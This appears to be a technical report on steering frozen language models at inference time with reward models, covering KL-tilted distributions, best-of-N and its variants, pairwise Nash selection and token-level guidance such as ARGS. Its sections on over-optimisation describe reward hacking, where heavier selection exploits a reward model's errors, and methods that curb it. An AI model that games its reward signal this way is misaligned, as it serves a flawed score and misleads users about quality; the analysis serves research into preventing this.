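# Steering language models at inference with external reward models and aligners, and the shortage of evaluators

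## What a reward model is and how it can steer a frozen language model

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes from the preceding text. Developers usually bring those probabilities closer to what people want by training the model, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference-time steering happens while the finished model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. A separate system, called an external evaluator, scores, compares or corrects the model's output, so the text that reaches the user depends on both systems. The most common evaluator is a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for the answer's quality. The model being steered is called the base model. Its developer has usually fine-tuned it already, and "frozen" means only that nobody changes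 it any further.

### From logits to whole answers

The small pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Learning" may be one token or two ("learn" and "-ing") (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*), and the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 holds about 128,000 tokens. At each step, the model's last layer produces a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit to get a weight for each token, then dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights. Adding a constant c to one token's logit therefore multiplies that token's weight by e^c before the division. Most of the mathematics of steering is this operation applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

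The program then samples. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a token that marks the end comes up. For a prompt x and an answer y of m tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

So the base model is also a probability distribution over complete answers, though one that nobody could ever write out in full.

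### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason for collecting comparisons. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The answer labeled as preferred suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date. The other says "Just say you were busy" and adds that professors have to deal with it.

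Labels like this contain no numbers, and a reward model has to produce one. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the S-shaped function σ by supposing that a person perceives each answer's true score plus a random error, and picks the answer with the higher total. The formula holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). Some allowance for error is necessary. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known projects in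 which annotators agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. The formula treats all such disagreement as noise around a single shared score, which is a strong assumption if people want different things.

To build the reward model itself, developers typically take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the following loss small on average over the preference pairs:

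loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, 0.69 at a tie, and 2.13 if the rejected answer leads by two points, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change its weights the most. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models are usually trained with a single pass through the data, because more passes tend to overfit.

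The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every answer's score on one prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself and can't be reliably compared with a score on another prompt.

### The objective and its solution

Korbak and colleagues show that a system trained to always produce the answer a reward model scores highest puts all its probability on that answer (or on a few tied ones) and loses everything else the base model could have written. They point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect search. In practice, researchers who maximised reward alone saw text become less fluent and more repetitive in tasks from translation to dialogue. Imperfect reward models add another reason not to maximise reward alone, because their scores are accurate only on text similar to their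 training data. Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of keeping the steered model close to the base model is to stay within the range where those scores are accurate.

The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away. Let q(y | x) be any candidate for the steered distribution. Its KL divergence from the base model is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) · log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) )

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it grows large when q puts much probability on answers that p makes very unlikely. The objective is to find the q that maximises

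J(q) = (expected reward under q) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where β, a positive number, sets the price of departing from the base model. Lambert describes a KL penalty of this sort as the most popular safeguard in preference training as of 2026.

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Write both terms as one sum:

J(q) = Σ q(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) ]

Because r equals β · log exp(r/β), the bracket is the same as −β log( q / (p · exp(r/β)) ). The product p · exp(r/β) looks almost like a distribution over answers, except that its values do not add up to one. Call their total Z(x) and divide by it:

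T(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Substituting T into the objective leaves

J(q) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ T)

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so T is the only best q. T is the tilted distribution, obtained by multiplying the base probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and renormalising. The reward model's arbitrary constant does not change T, because adding 10 to every score on a prompt multiplies every term and the total Z(x) by the same factor.

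The form is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) describes how several fields arrived at it independently. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

Papers define β differently. From here on, β multiplies the KL term, as in Rafailov and colleagues, Lambert, and a recent paper on personalised decoding, *EXACT* (2026), so a smaller β means stronger steering. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead weights the KL term by 1/β, so its solution contains exp(βr) and a larger β means stronger steering. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also uses exp(βr). There, β = 0 gives the base model, and the paper allows negative values for cases where the reward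 model may be badly wrong. Even within one convention, a value of β means little without its reward model. When β multiplies the KL term, for example, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

### Three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. The products are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, and their total Z is 2.154. Dividing each product by Z gives steered probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

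B is the most likely answer even though C has the highest reward, because the base model gives B three times the probability of C, and C's one-point lead in reward makes up only a factor of 2.72. At β = 1, the objective is expected reward minus KL divergence from the base model, and the tilted distribution maximizes it. Its expected reward is 1.06 and its KL divergence is 0.30, for a total of 0.77. The unchanged base model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no KL divergence, for a total of 0.5. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a KL divergence of 2.30, for a total of −0.30.

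| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

In a paper with the opposite convention, β = 0.5 would give 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20 instead of the values in the fourth row.

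The multiplication also limits steering to reweighting answers that the base model might have written anyway. An answer with a base probability of one in a billion needs a reward about 20.7β higher to become as likely as an answer that the base model was nearly certain to give.

### Why every practical method approximates

The example works because all three answers can be listed. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 10⁵¹ possible strings of ten tokens and about 10⁵¹¹ of a hundred, and the reward model would have to score every one to compute Z(x) exactly. Zeng and colleagues note that the exact solution requires knowing all available actions. Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

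Two methods partly avoid the problem of computing Z(x). Z(x) cancels in the ratio of two answers' tilted probabilities, so a program that knows the base probabilities can compute exactly how much more likely one finished answer should be than another. Rejection sampling draws from T without computing Z(x). It samples an answer from the base model, keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise tries again. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this takes 3.4 attempts on average. But it requires a known upper limit on the reward, and the average number of attempts, exp(r_max/β)/Z(x), becomes impractically large when good answers are rare and β is small.

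Another route is to tilt one token at a time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule, which adds a weight w times the reward of the answer so far to each candidate token's log-probability, then applies softmax. The weight w corresponds to 1/β. The sum now has 128,000 terms instead of 10⁵¹¹, which a computer handles easily. But the reward now scores an unfinished answer, and the exact correction for a token would depend on how all possible continuations would score, which again requires an infeasible sum. Rashid and colleagues therefore warn that sampling by this rule need not reproduce the tilted distribution over complete answers.

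Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning is also an approximation, since it searches for weights whose output distribution is close to T. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning and inference-time methods as two ways of reaching the same target, and they distinguish two problems. The target may be bad because the reward model scores answers incorrectly, or the method may approximate a good target poorly. More computation helps only with the second problem. If the target is bad, more computation may make the output worse by bringing it closer to that target.

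### Where an evaluator can act, and what access it needs

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the step-by-step choice of tokens. The access a method requires matters at least as much to anyone who wants to use it.

| Point of intervention | What happens there | Access to the base model |
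|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Added text states what the answer should be like; a judge's scores can guide the choice of that text | Text only |
| The next token | Rewards shift the token probabilities at every step | Logits or next-token probabilities |
| The choice among finished answers | A reward model scores several samples and the system returns the best (best-of-N) | Text only, with several samples per prompt |
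| A rewrite | An aligner turns the draft answer into a corrected one | Text only |
| Internal activations | The system shifts the model's hidden states in a chosen direction | Weights, or a running copy open to inspection |
| The weights | Fine-tuning, for comparison | Weights and gradients |

Companies that sell access to closed models typically return text and keep the weights private. Open-weight models expose strictly more, as *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes, so methods developed on them often don't work on closed ones. Some services let customers add a fixed bias to chosen tokens' logits without showing them the full list of logits. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) learns one set of biases from sampled answers and applies it at every step, whatever the context. Because the biases are fixed, they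 are easy to store and audit but much less expressive than a reward model that responds to the text so far.

Prompting works almost anywhere, but *PromptCD* (2026) describes the effects of prompting as often inconsistent. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that a prompt must fit into a limited context. Token-level guidance gives finer control, but the evaluator must run while the user waits.

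### Why not fine-tune?

The usual argument for steering a frozen model rather than fine-tuning it is expense. Rashid and colleagues call fine-tuning prohibitively costly for most users, whereas a reward model can be smaller than the model it steers and can serve several base models. According to Lambert's textbook, developers of the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates, on 256 processors each, for 36 hours, which is roughly 37,000 processor-hours for one stage. The stage that trained on preferences was much cheaper, at about 18 hours on 64 processors per run, and Pan and colleagues concede that training only a small add-on has made fine-tuning considerably cheaper. Expense alone looks like a weaker argument than its frequent repetition suggests, particularly since fine-tuning is paid for once and steering adds to the cost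 of every answer.

Other reasons for steering a frozen model are stronger. Fine-tuning can overwrite abilities the model already had, while a frozen model keeps them, at least once the steering is switched off. The steering can also change from one request to the next, which matters when users differ or change their minds. And a customer without the weights may have no way to fine-tune the model. This last reason is probably the strongest, but it supports only some of the methods. A customer who receives only text from a closed model can't use a reward model to guide its tokens either, but can still change the prompt, choose among finished answers or rewrite an answer.

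## Choosing among complete answers with a reward model

Best-of-N is the simplest way to choose among complete answers, and its only setting is N, the number of answers to sample. The program samples N answers independently from the base model, scores each one with the reward model, and shows the user the answer with the highest score.

The three-answer example from the previous section shows how best-of-N changes the output. The base model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With N = 4, the user sees A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. The user sees B if at least one sample is B and none is C, which has probability 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴, or 0.53, and sees C with the remaining probability of 0.34. The expected reward is 1.21, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.52. The tilted distribution with the same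 expected reward (at β ≈ 0.80) has a KL divergence of 0.47, so best-of-N departs from the base model only slightly more than necessary here.

### The cost of N answers

Best-of-N generates N times as many tokens as a single answer, and the reward model must score all N answers. The wait grows more slowly than N because a processor can generate several answers in parallel. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model took 0.83 seconds to generate four candidates for one step of a solution and 1.82 seconds to generate sixteen.

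The other cost is the distance from the base model. Suppose that no two answers share a score and that each has a tiny probability. Let u be an answer's percentile by reward among the base model's answers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For a single sample, u is uniform. The highest of N samples has density N·u^(N−1), and the KL divergence of that density from the uniform one is

log N − (N−1)/N

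The KL divergence, measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms, is about 1.84 at N = 16 and 4.55 at N = 256, so sixteen times the computation adds only 2.7 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most double the better answer's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the N samples rarely contain the same answer twice. It can badly overstate how far best-of-N moves from the original model on short factual questions, where the model often gives the same answer.

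Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen answer beats a fresh sample from the base model at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 94% at N = 16. If all N + 1 answers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. But the same reward model both chooses the answer and scores the comparison, so the 94% does not measure how often a person would prefer the chosen answer.

### Soft best-of-N

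*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) adds a second setting, written β in this report. The program samples and scores N answers as before, gives each one a weight of exp(r/β), and draws one at random with probability proportional to its weight. If the four samples are A, A, B and C and β = 1, the weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The user then sees C 61% of the time, B 22% and A 17%, whereas ordinary best-of-N would always return C.

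As β shrinks toward zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. As β grows, all N samples become equally likely and the output returns to that of the base model. With β fixed and N growing, the output converges to the tilted distribution T. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(T ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ sinh²(1/(2β)) / N

At β = 0.5 and N = 16, the bound is 0.09, which is close. At β = 0.1 and N = 256, it is over 21, which guarantees nothing. Strong steering puts most of the probability on rare answers, which no rule can pick unless they appear among the samples. The same paper shows, in a simplified model where each token has its own reward, that choosing among whole blocks of text gets less efficient as the blocks get longer. This is one reason to score answers before they are finished, the subject of the next section.

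### Drafting with a smaller model

Best-of-N uses most of its compute to have a large model write many answers that are then discarded. In Guided Speculative Inference, a small model writes the candidates instead, one step of a solution at a time. A blank line ends each step.

1. The small model drafts n candidates for the next step.
2. The reward model scores each draft, and the base model computes its probability. One parallel pass over the existing text is enough for this, which is much faster than writing it.
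3. The program adds a correction to each reward, β · log(base model's probability / small model's probability).
4. It picks one draft by soft best-of-N, using the corrected rewards.
5. If the chosen draft's corrected reward reaches a threshold (0.5 in the experiments), the program appends it to the solution. Otherwise the base model writes n candidates itself and the program picks among those by soft best-of-N with ordinary rewards.

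The correction follows from rewriting the tilted distribution. With p for the base model and s for the small one,

p(y) · exp(r/β) = s(y) · exp( r/β + log(p(y)/s(y)) )

Tilting the small model by the corrected reward thus has the same target as tilting the base model by the plain reward. Geuter and colleagues prove that the output approaches this target as n grows, even without the fallback in step 5. But at the settings used in their experiments, equivalent to β = 0.05 with rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees a divergence below one nat only with more than 10¹⁷ drafts per step, even if the two models were identical. The condition is sufficient, but far fewer drafts may be enough. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which used at most 256 drafts.

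The tests used a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model with the 14-billion-parameter base model on five sets of mathematics and science questions. With 16 drafts per step, the program accepted 91.5% of the drafted steps. It produced 51% more steps per second than soft best-of-N on the base model alone, and its accuracy was 3% lower in relative terms. Its solutions had somewhat more steps, so total time fell by less, at most 28%. Accuracy was clearly higher than with the small model alone, and on some datasets it matched or passed the base model's. The 7-billion-parameter reward model took up a good part of the remaining time.

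The correction sometimes penalizes correct drafts. At β = 0.05, a draft loses half a point of reward if the base model gives it about 22,000 times less probability than the small model does. An average gap of 0.2 in log-probability per token produces that ratio over a step of 50 tokens. In one reported case, the program rejected correct steps because the base model tends to word them differently. The method also needs the base model's probabilities for text that it did not write, so a customer who receives only text cannot use it.

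### When more samples make the answer worse

All of this assumes that the goal is to maximise the reward model's score. But suppose that 10% of the base model's answers to a prompt are good, 89% are mediocre, and 1% are bad but get the reward model's highest scores, perhaps because they are long and confident. The reward model correctly ranks the mediocre answers below the good ones, so it misjudges only 1% of the answers.

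Best-of-N returns a good answer if the samples include at least one good answer and none of the overrated ones. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.89^N.

| N | Good answer | Overrated bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 33% | 4% |
| 16 | 70% | 15% |
| 23 | 73% | 21% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

The average score rises throughout the table as N increases, but real quality peaks at N = 23 and then collapses. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It can happen without any model trying to cheat, because searching over more samples finds the reward model's mistakes as efficiently as it finds good answers.

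Real reward models behave similarly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-N with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and checked the final answers. With OASST, a small reward model, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder and mostly non-mathematical tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

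### Reward error and coverage

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use two quantities to analyze how much of this damage a better selection rule could avoid. One is the mean squared reward error, ε², which is the average of (score − true quality)² over answers that the base model writes. In the example, suppose true quality is 1 for good answers and 0 for the rest, and the reward model scores mediocre, good and overrated answers 0, 1 and 2. Then only the overrated 1% contribute to the error, and ε² = 0.01 × 2² = 0.04.

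The other quantity is coverage. Let π be some better way of answering, used as a standard of comparison. Its coverage is

C = average, over answers y drawn from π, of π(y) / p(y)

If π picks only good answers, in the same proportions as the base model writes them, then C is one divided by the share of the base model's answers that are good, so C is 10 in the example. Despite the name, a large C means that the base model covers the good answers poorly.

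Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that works by sampling answers, scoring them and looking up their probabilities. For any such method and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a problem on which the method's expected quality falls short of the standard by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

If ε² = 0.01 and good answers make up 1% of the base model's output, C is 100 and the unavoidable shortfall is 0.25 on a quality scale that runs from 0 to at least 1. If good answers make up 4%, the shortfall is 0.125. This is a worst case, and a particular reward model's errors may do less harm. But more computation can't remove the bound, because it depends only on the reward model's accuracy and the base model's ability.

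For best-of-N, the same paper bounds the shortfall by two terms, roughly C/N and √(N · ε²). The first shrinks as N grows because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can multiply the probability of any answer by up to N, including the answers that the reward model gets most wrong, so the average squared error among returned answers can be up to N times ε². The paper also constructs problems on which this growth occurs. Because N determines both the chance of finding a good answer and how far the output can depart from the base model, the best compromise leaves a shortfall of around (C · ε²)^(1/3) instead of (C · ε²)^(1/2). If C · ε² is one in a million, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, leaving aside constants and logarithms. The best N also differs from prompt to prompt, and a user cannot observe it directly.

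### Pessimistic selection

Their own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which charges for the average ratio between new and old probabilities instead of the average logarithm of that ratio, and so punishes large increases much more heavily. The best distribution under this penalty is

p(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

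where λ is whatever cutoff makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below λ never appear. Above it, an answer's probability grows in a straight line with its score, where the tilted distribution grows exponentially.

The program samples and scores N answers, sorts them by score and computes the cutoff λ from the scores. It then goes through the answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to (r − λ)/β, where r is the answer's score, and returns the first one it accepts. The number of samples required grows roughly in proportion to 1/β. At β = 0.1, it is on the order of ten, compared with about 22,000 for rejection sampling from the exponentially tilted distribution.

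Suppose the scores are again 0, 1 and 2, with unlimited samples and the best possible β for each rule. The exponential tilt, which soft best-of-N converges to, returns a good answer 35% of the time, while the linear rule returns one 83% of the time. If the overrated answers score 1.1 instead of 2, the gap narrows to 83% for the exponential tilt and 90% for the linear rule. Ordinary best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores and fails in both cases once N is large.

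Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, InferenceTimePessimism matches their lower bound up to a constant factor. They also prove that, for any fixed β, its quality never falls below a certain level, however large N becomes. The right β depends on C and ε², which a user doesn't know. In their main comparison on GSM8K, they allowed both methods 8,192 samples per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and reported results for the best β they found. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, with margins of about one point.

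| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The algorithm helps with the weakest reward model but makes little or no difference with the two strongest. Switching from OASST to Llama-RM improves results far more than changing the selection rule. The authors suspect that right-or-wrong scoring hides part of the algorithm's benefit, because their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already near-optimal under such scoring. They expect a larger benefit when graders also judge the reasoning, but leave testing this to future work.

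Yu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on InferenceTimePessimism, call it too conservative because it penalises all departures from the base model, even those the reward model scores correctly. Their alternative, caution, lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers only. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. The network predicts badly on text unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its squared prediction error from the reward before applying best-of-N. Training the network requires prompts but no quality labels.

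On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy at N = 512 was still 81.1%. Out of 1,000 samples for one problem, the reward model ranked first a long, wrong solution that ignored the required format for the final answer, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from enforcing the format. On BigBench-Hard, using the reward model made the choice of answers worse, and the penalty only partly made up for it. Choosing the most familiar answer without the reward model gave 22.1% accuracy at N = 512, while combining the reward model with the penalty gave 11.0%.

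### Finding the peak

Another response to over-optimisation is to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction in which every bidder estimates an item's value. The highest bidder has usually overestimated it, which economists call the winner's curse. Likewise, the highest-scoring of N answers tends to have a score that is too high, and more so as N grows.

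Best-of-N returns an answer at score percentile u with density N·u^(N−1), which shifts toward the top as N increases. If true quality improves with the score over most of the range but drops near the very top, quality rises and then falls as N grows, because a moderate N puts most of the weight on the good region and a large N shifts it past that region. The table of good and overrated answers above uses this calculation, with the good answers between the 89th and 99th percentiles.

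Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that expected true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. It could therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline steadily. Their title for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four possibilities. The theorem itself is also too strong, because quality can have more than one turning point. For example, if the good answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of reward and those in the top 0.1%, best-of-N returns a good answer 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 45 and 63% at N = 1,000. Best-of-N does have a single peak if quality first rises and then falls with the reward percentile, which is probably the common case.

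The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. Averaging over N gives the density (μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)), which is nearly exponential in the reward percentile u. The result is therefore close to the tilted distribution with percentiles as rewards. When the two have the same expected reward, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007. Best-of-Poisson needs only one setting, μ, while soft best-of-N needs two. Best-of-Poisson still over-optimises if μ is too large.

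The HedgeTune algorithm searches for the setting at which expected true quality peaks. It takes a set of answers with both reward-model and true-quality scores, and converts the reward-model scores to percentiles. From these it estimates how expected true quality would change with a small increase in N, in μ or in the strength of soft best-of-N, then solves numerically for the value at which that change is zero. For soft best-of-N, this is the point where true quality and percentile are no longer correlated among the returned answers, so favoring high scores more strongly gains nothing. If the curve has several turning points, the solver may return a trough instead of the peak.

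The true-quality scores are hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge the need for them as a main limitation, and suggest using an LLM judge or a stronger reward model that would be too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune therefore needs a better evaluator than the original reward model, though only once. If the judge is wrong about the same answers as the reward model, HedgeTune will choose the setting that the judge scores highest instead of the one with the highest true quality.

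The labelled set must also be large enough to contain the mistakes that matter. In the example, a set of 100 labelled answers has a 37% chance of including none of the overrated 1%, and HedgeTune would then set no limit on N. The more realistic experiment with HedgeTune used far more data, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and took the score of a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, as true quality. Tuning reached the peak wherever there was one, and where a small reward model consistently disagreed with AlpacaRM, the best choice was not to steer. This shows that tuning works when true scores are plentiful, but not how well it works with the few hundred human judgments that a small developer might afford.

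### Comparing answers in pairs

Every method so far gives each answer a single score, and under the Bradley-Terry model these scores always put the answers in a consistent order. A group's preferences may have no consistent order, even when each member's preferences do. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

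*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Its Best-of-Nash algorithm samples N answers and compares every pair, which requires 2,016 comparisons at N = 64. It then computes a Nash equilibrium and draws the output from it. The equilibrium is a probability distribution over the N answers such that none of them would be preferred more than half the time to an answer drawn from it. In the cycle above, each answer gets a probability of one third. If one answer beats all the others, it gets all the probability.

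Finding the equilibrium exactly becomes slow for large N, and Nash Mirror Descent is a faster alternative. It starts from equal probabilities and repeatedly multiplies each answer's probability by exp(w/β), where w is the answer's win rate against the current mixture. This is the tilting formula with a win rate in place of a reward. The method needs just as many comparisons and speeds up only the computation after them.

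The main experiments tested both algorithms on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and N = 64. An LLM judge compared each output with a reference answer, and draws counted as half a win. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of general requests, the win rate rose from 44.1% for the base model to 68.8% with Best-of-Nash and 67.8% with Nash Mirror Descent. A separate test with N = 128 used a reward model and a preference model trained on the same pairs from the same 4-billion-parameter starting point. Ordinary best-of-N won 64.0% of comparisons and Best-of-Nash won 68.0%, a difference of about four prompts if that test also used 100.

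Cycles probably don't explain the improvement. Returning the answer with the highest average win rate against the other samples, a rule with no special handling of cycles, came within about three points of Best-of-Nash on every dataset. In 73.8% of the sets of 64 answers examined, this answer also beat every other one head to head, so both rules chose the same answer. Even the remaining quarter is weak evidence about cycles in people's actual preferences, because the comparisons came from a trained preference model. Direct comparison may just be a more accurate way to use the same training data.

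Pairwise selection is also vulnerable to errors in the preference model. The bound in its guarantee grows with the preference model's error multiplied by a stricter form of coverage, which equals one divided by the probability of the least likely answer. That number is astronomically large for complete answers from a language model, and the theorem requires even more samples than that, so it is informative only when there are few possible answers. Hosseini and colleagues also concede that fine-tuning remains necessary where the base model almost never writes a good answer. If one answer in 10,000 is good, 64 samples include a good one about 0.6% of the time, regardless of the selection rule.

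## Scoring unfinished answers during decoding

Best-of-N generates N complete answers and discards all but one, even if some had clearly gone wrong by the tenth word. A program that scores unfinished answers can drop a bad beginning early, or change the probabilities for the next token before the base model chooses it. Both methods require scoring a partial answer, but ordinary reward models are trained only on complete ones.

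### ARGS

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used the ordinary reward model anyway. At each step, their program does the following:

1. It takes the k tokens that the base model considers most likely.
2. It appends each of them in turn to the text so far and runs the reward model on the result.
3. It gives each candidate the score log-probability + w · reward.
4. It keeps the token with the highest score and moves on to the next position.

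As before, w corresponds to 1/β, and at w = 0 the procedure is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. A second version samples the token from the softmax of the scores, which gave more varied text and slightly lower rewards.

The researchers ran their main test on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, after fine-tuning it on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a large set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the reward model from the same fine-tuned model, and it picked the preferred answer in 74.6% of held-out pairs. They limited answers to 128 tokens. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, which did best on validation data, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding.

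That percentage means little by itself, because adding 10 to every score would turn the same improvement into about 7%. A bigger problem is that the reward model that steered the text also graded it. A method that picks tokens for their effect on a score can be expected to raise that score, whether or not the answers get better.

Khanov and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 to rate pairs of answers to 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the comparisons with greedy decoding, but only 54.33% and 55.33% of those with two common forms of random sampling. Counting ties in its favour inflates these figures. If a tenth of comparisons ended in a tie, two equally good methods would each "win or tie" 55% of the time. The test thus shows a real advantage over greedy decoding and perhaps none over ordinary sampling. Some of the gain over greedy decoding may come from avoiding repetition. In one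 published example, about a Christmas light show, the greedy model repeats the same question about strings of lights until it reaches the length limit, while ARGS gives a plan.

As w grows, the average reward rises and then falls. This isn't over-optimisation, because the score itself drops. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours tokens that maximise the score of the text so far but lead to a worse complete answer, which would make the drop a failure of the search.

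### Why partial scores can be arbitrary

Rashid and colleagues object to scoring partial answers with a reward model trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. They prove that such a model can minimise the loss and still give partial answers arbitrary scores, because the loss compares only complete answers.

Their example is a reward model that gives zero to every partial answer and the correct score to every complete one. Its training loss is as low as possible. During decoding, however, it adds the same number to the logits of all candidate tokens at every step before the last, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. The reward can therefore influence only the final token.

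By then it may be too late to correct a poor first token. Suppose the base model is equally likely to start with either of two tokens, and that every answer starting with the first earns a reward of 0, while every answer starting with the second earns 2. Under the tilted distribution at β = 1, 88% of answers start with the second token. Guided by the reward model in the example, the program chooses that token only 50% of the time, and its later choices can't make up the difference.

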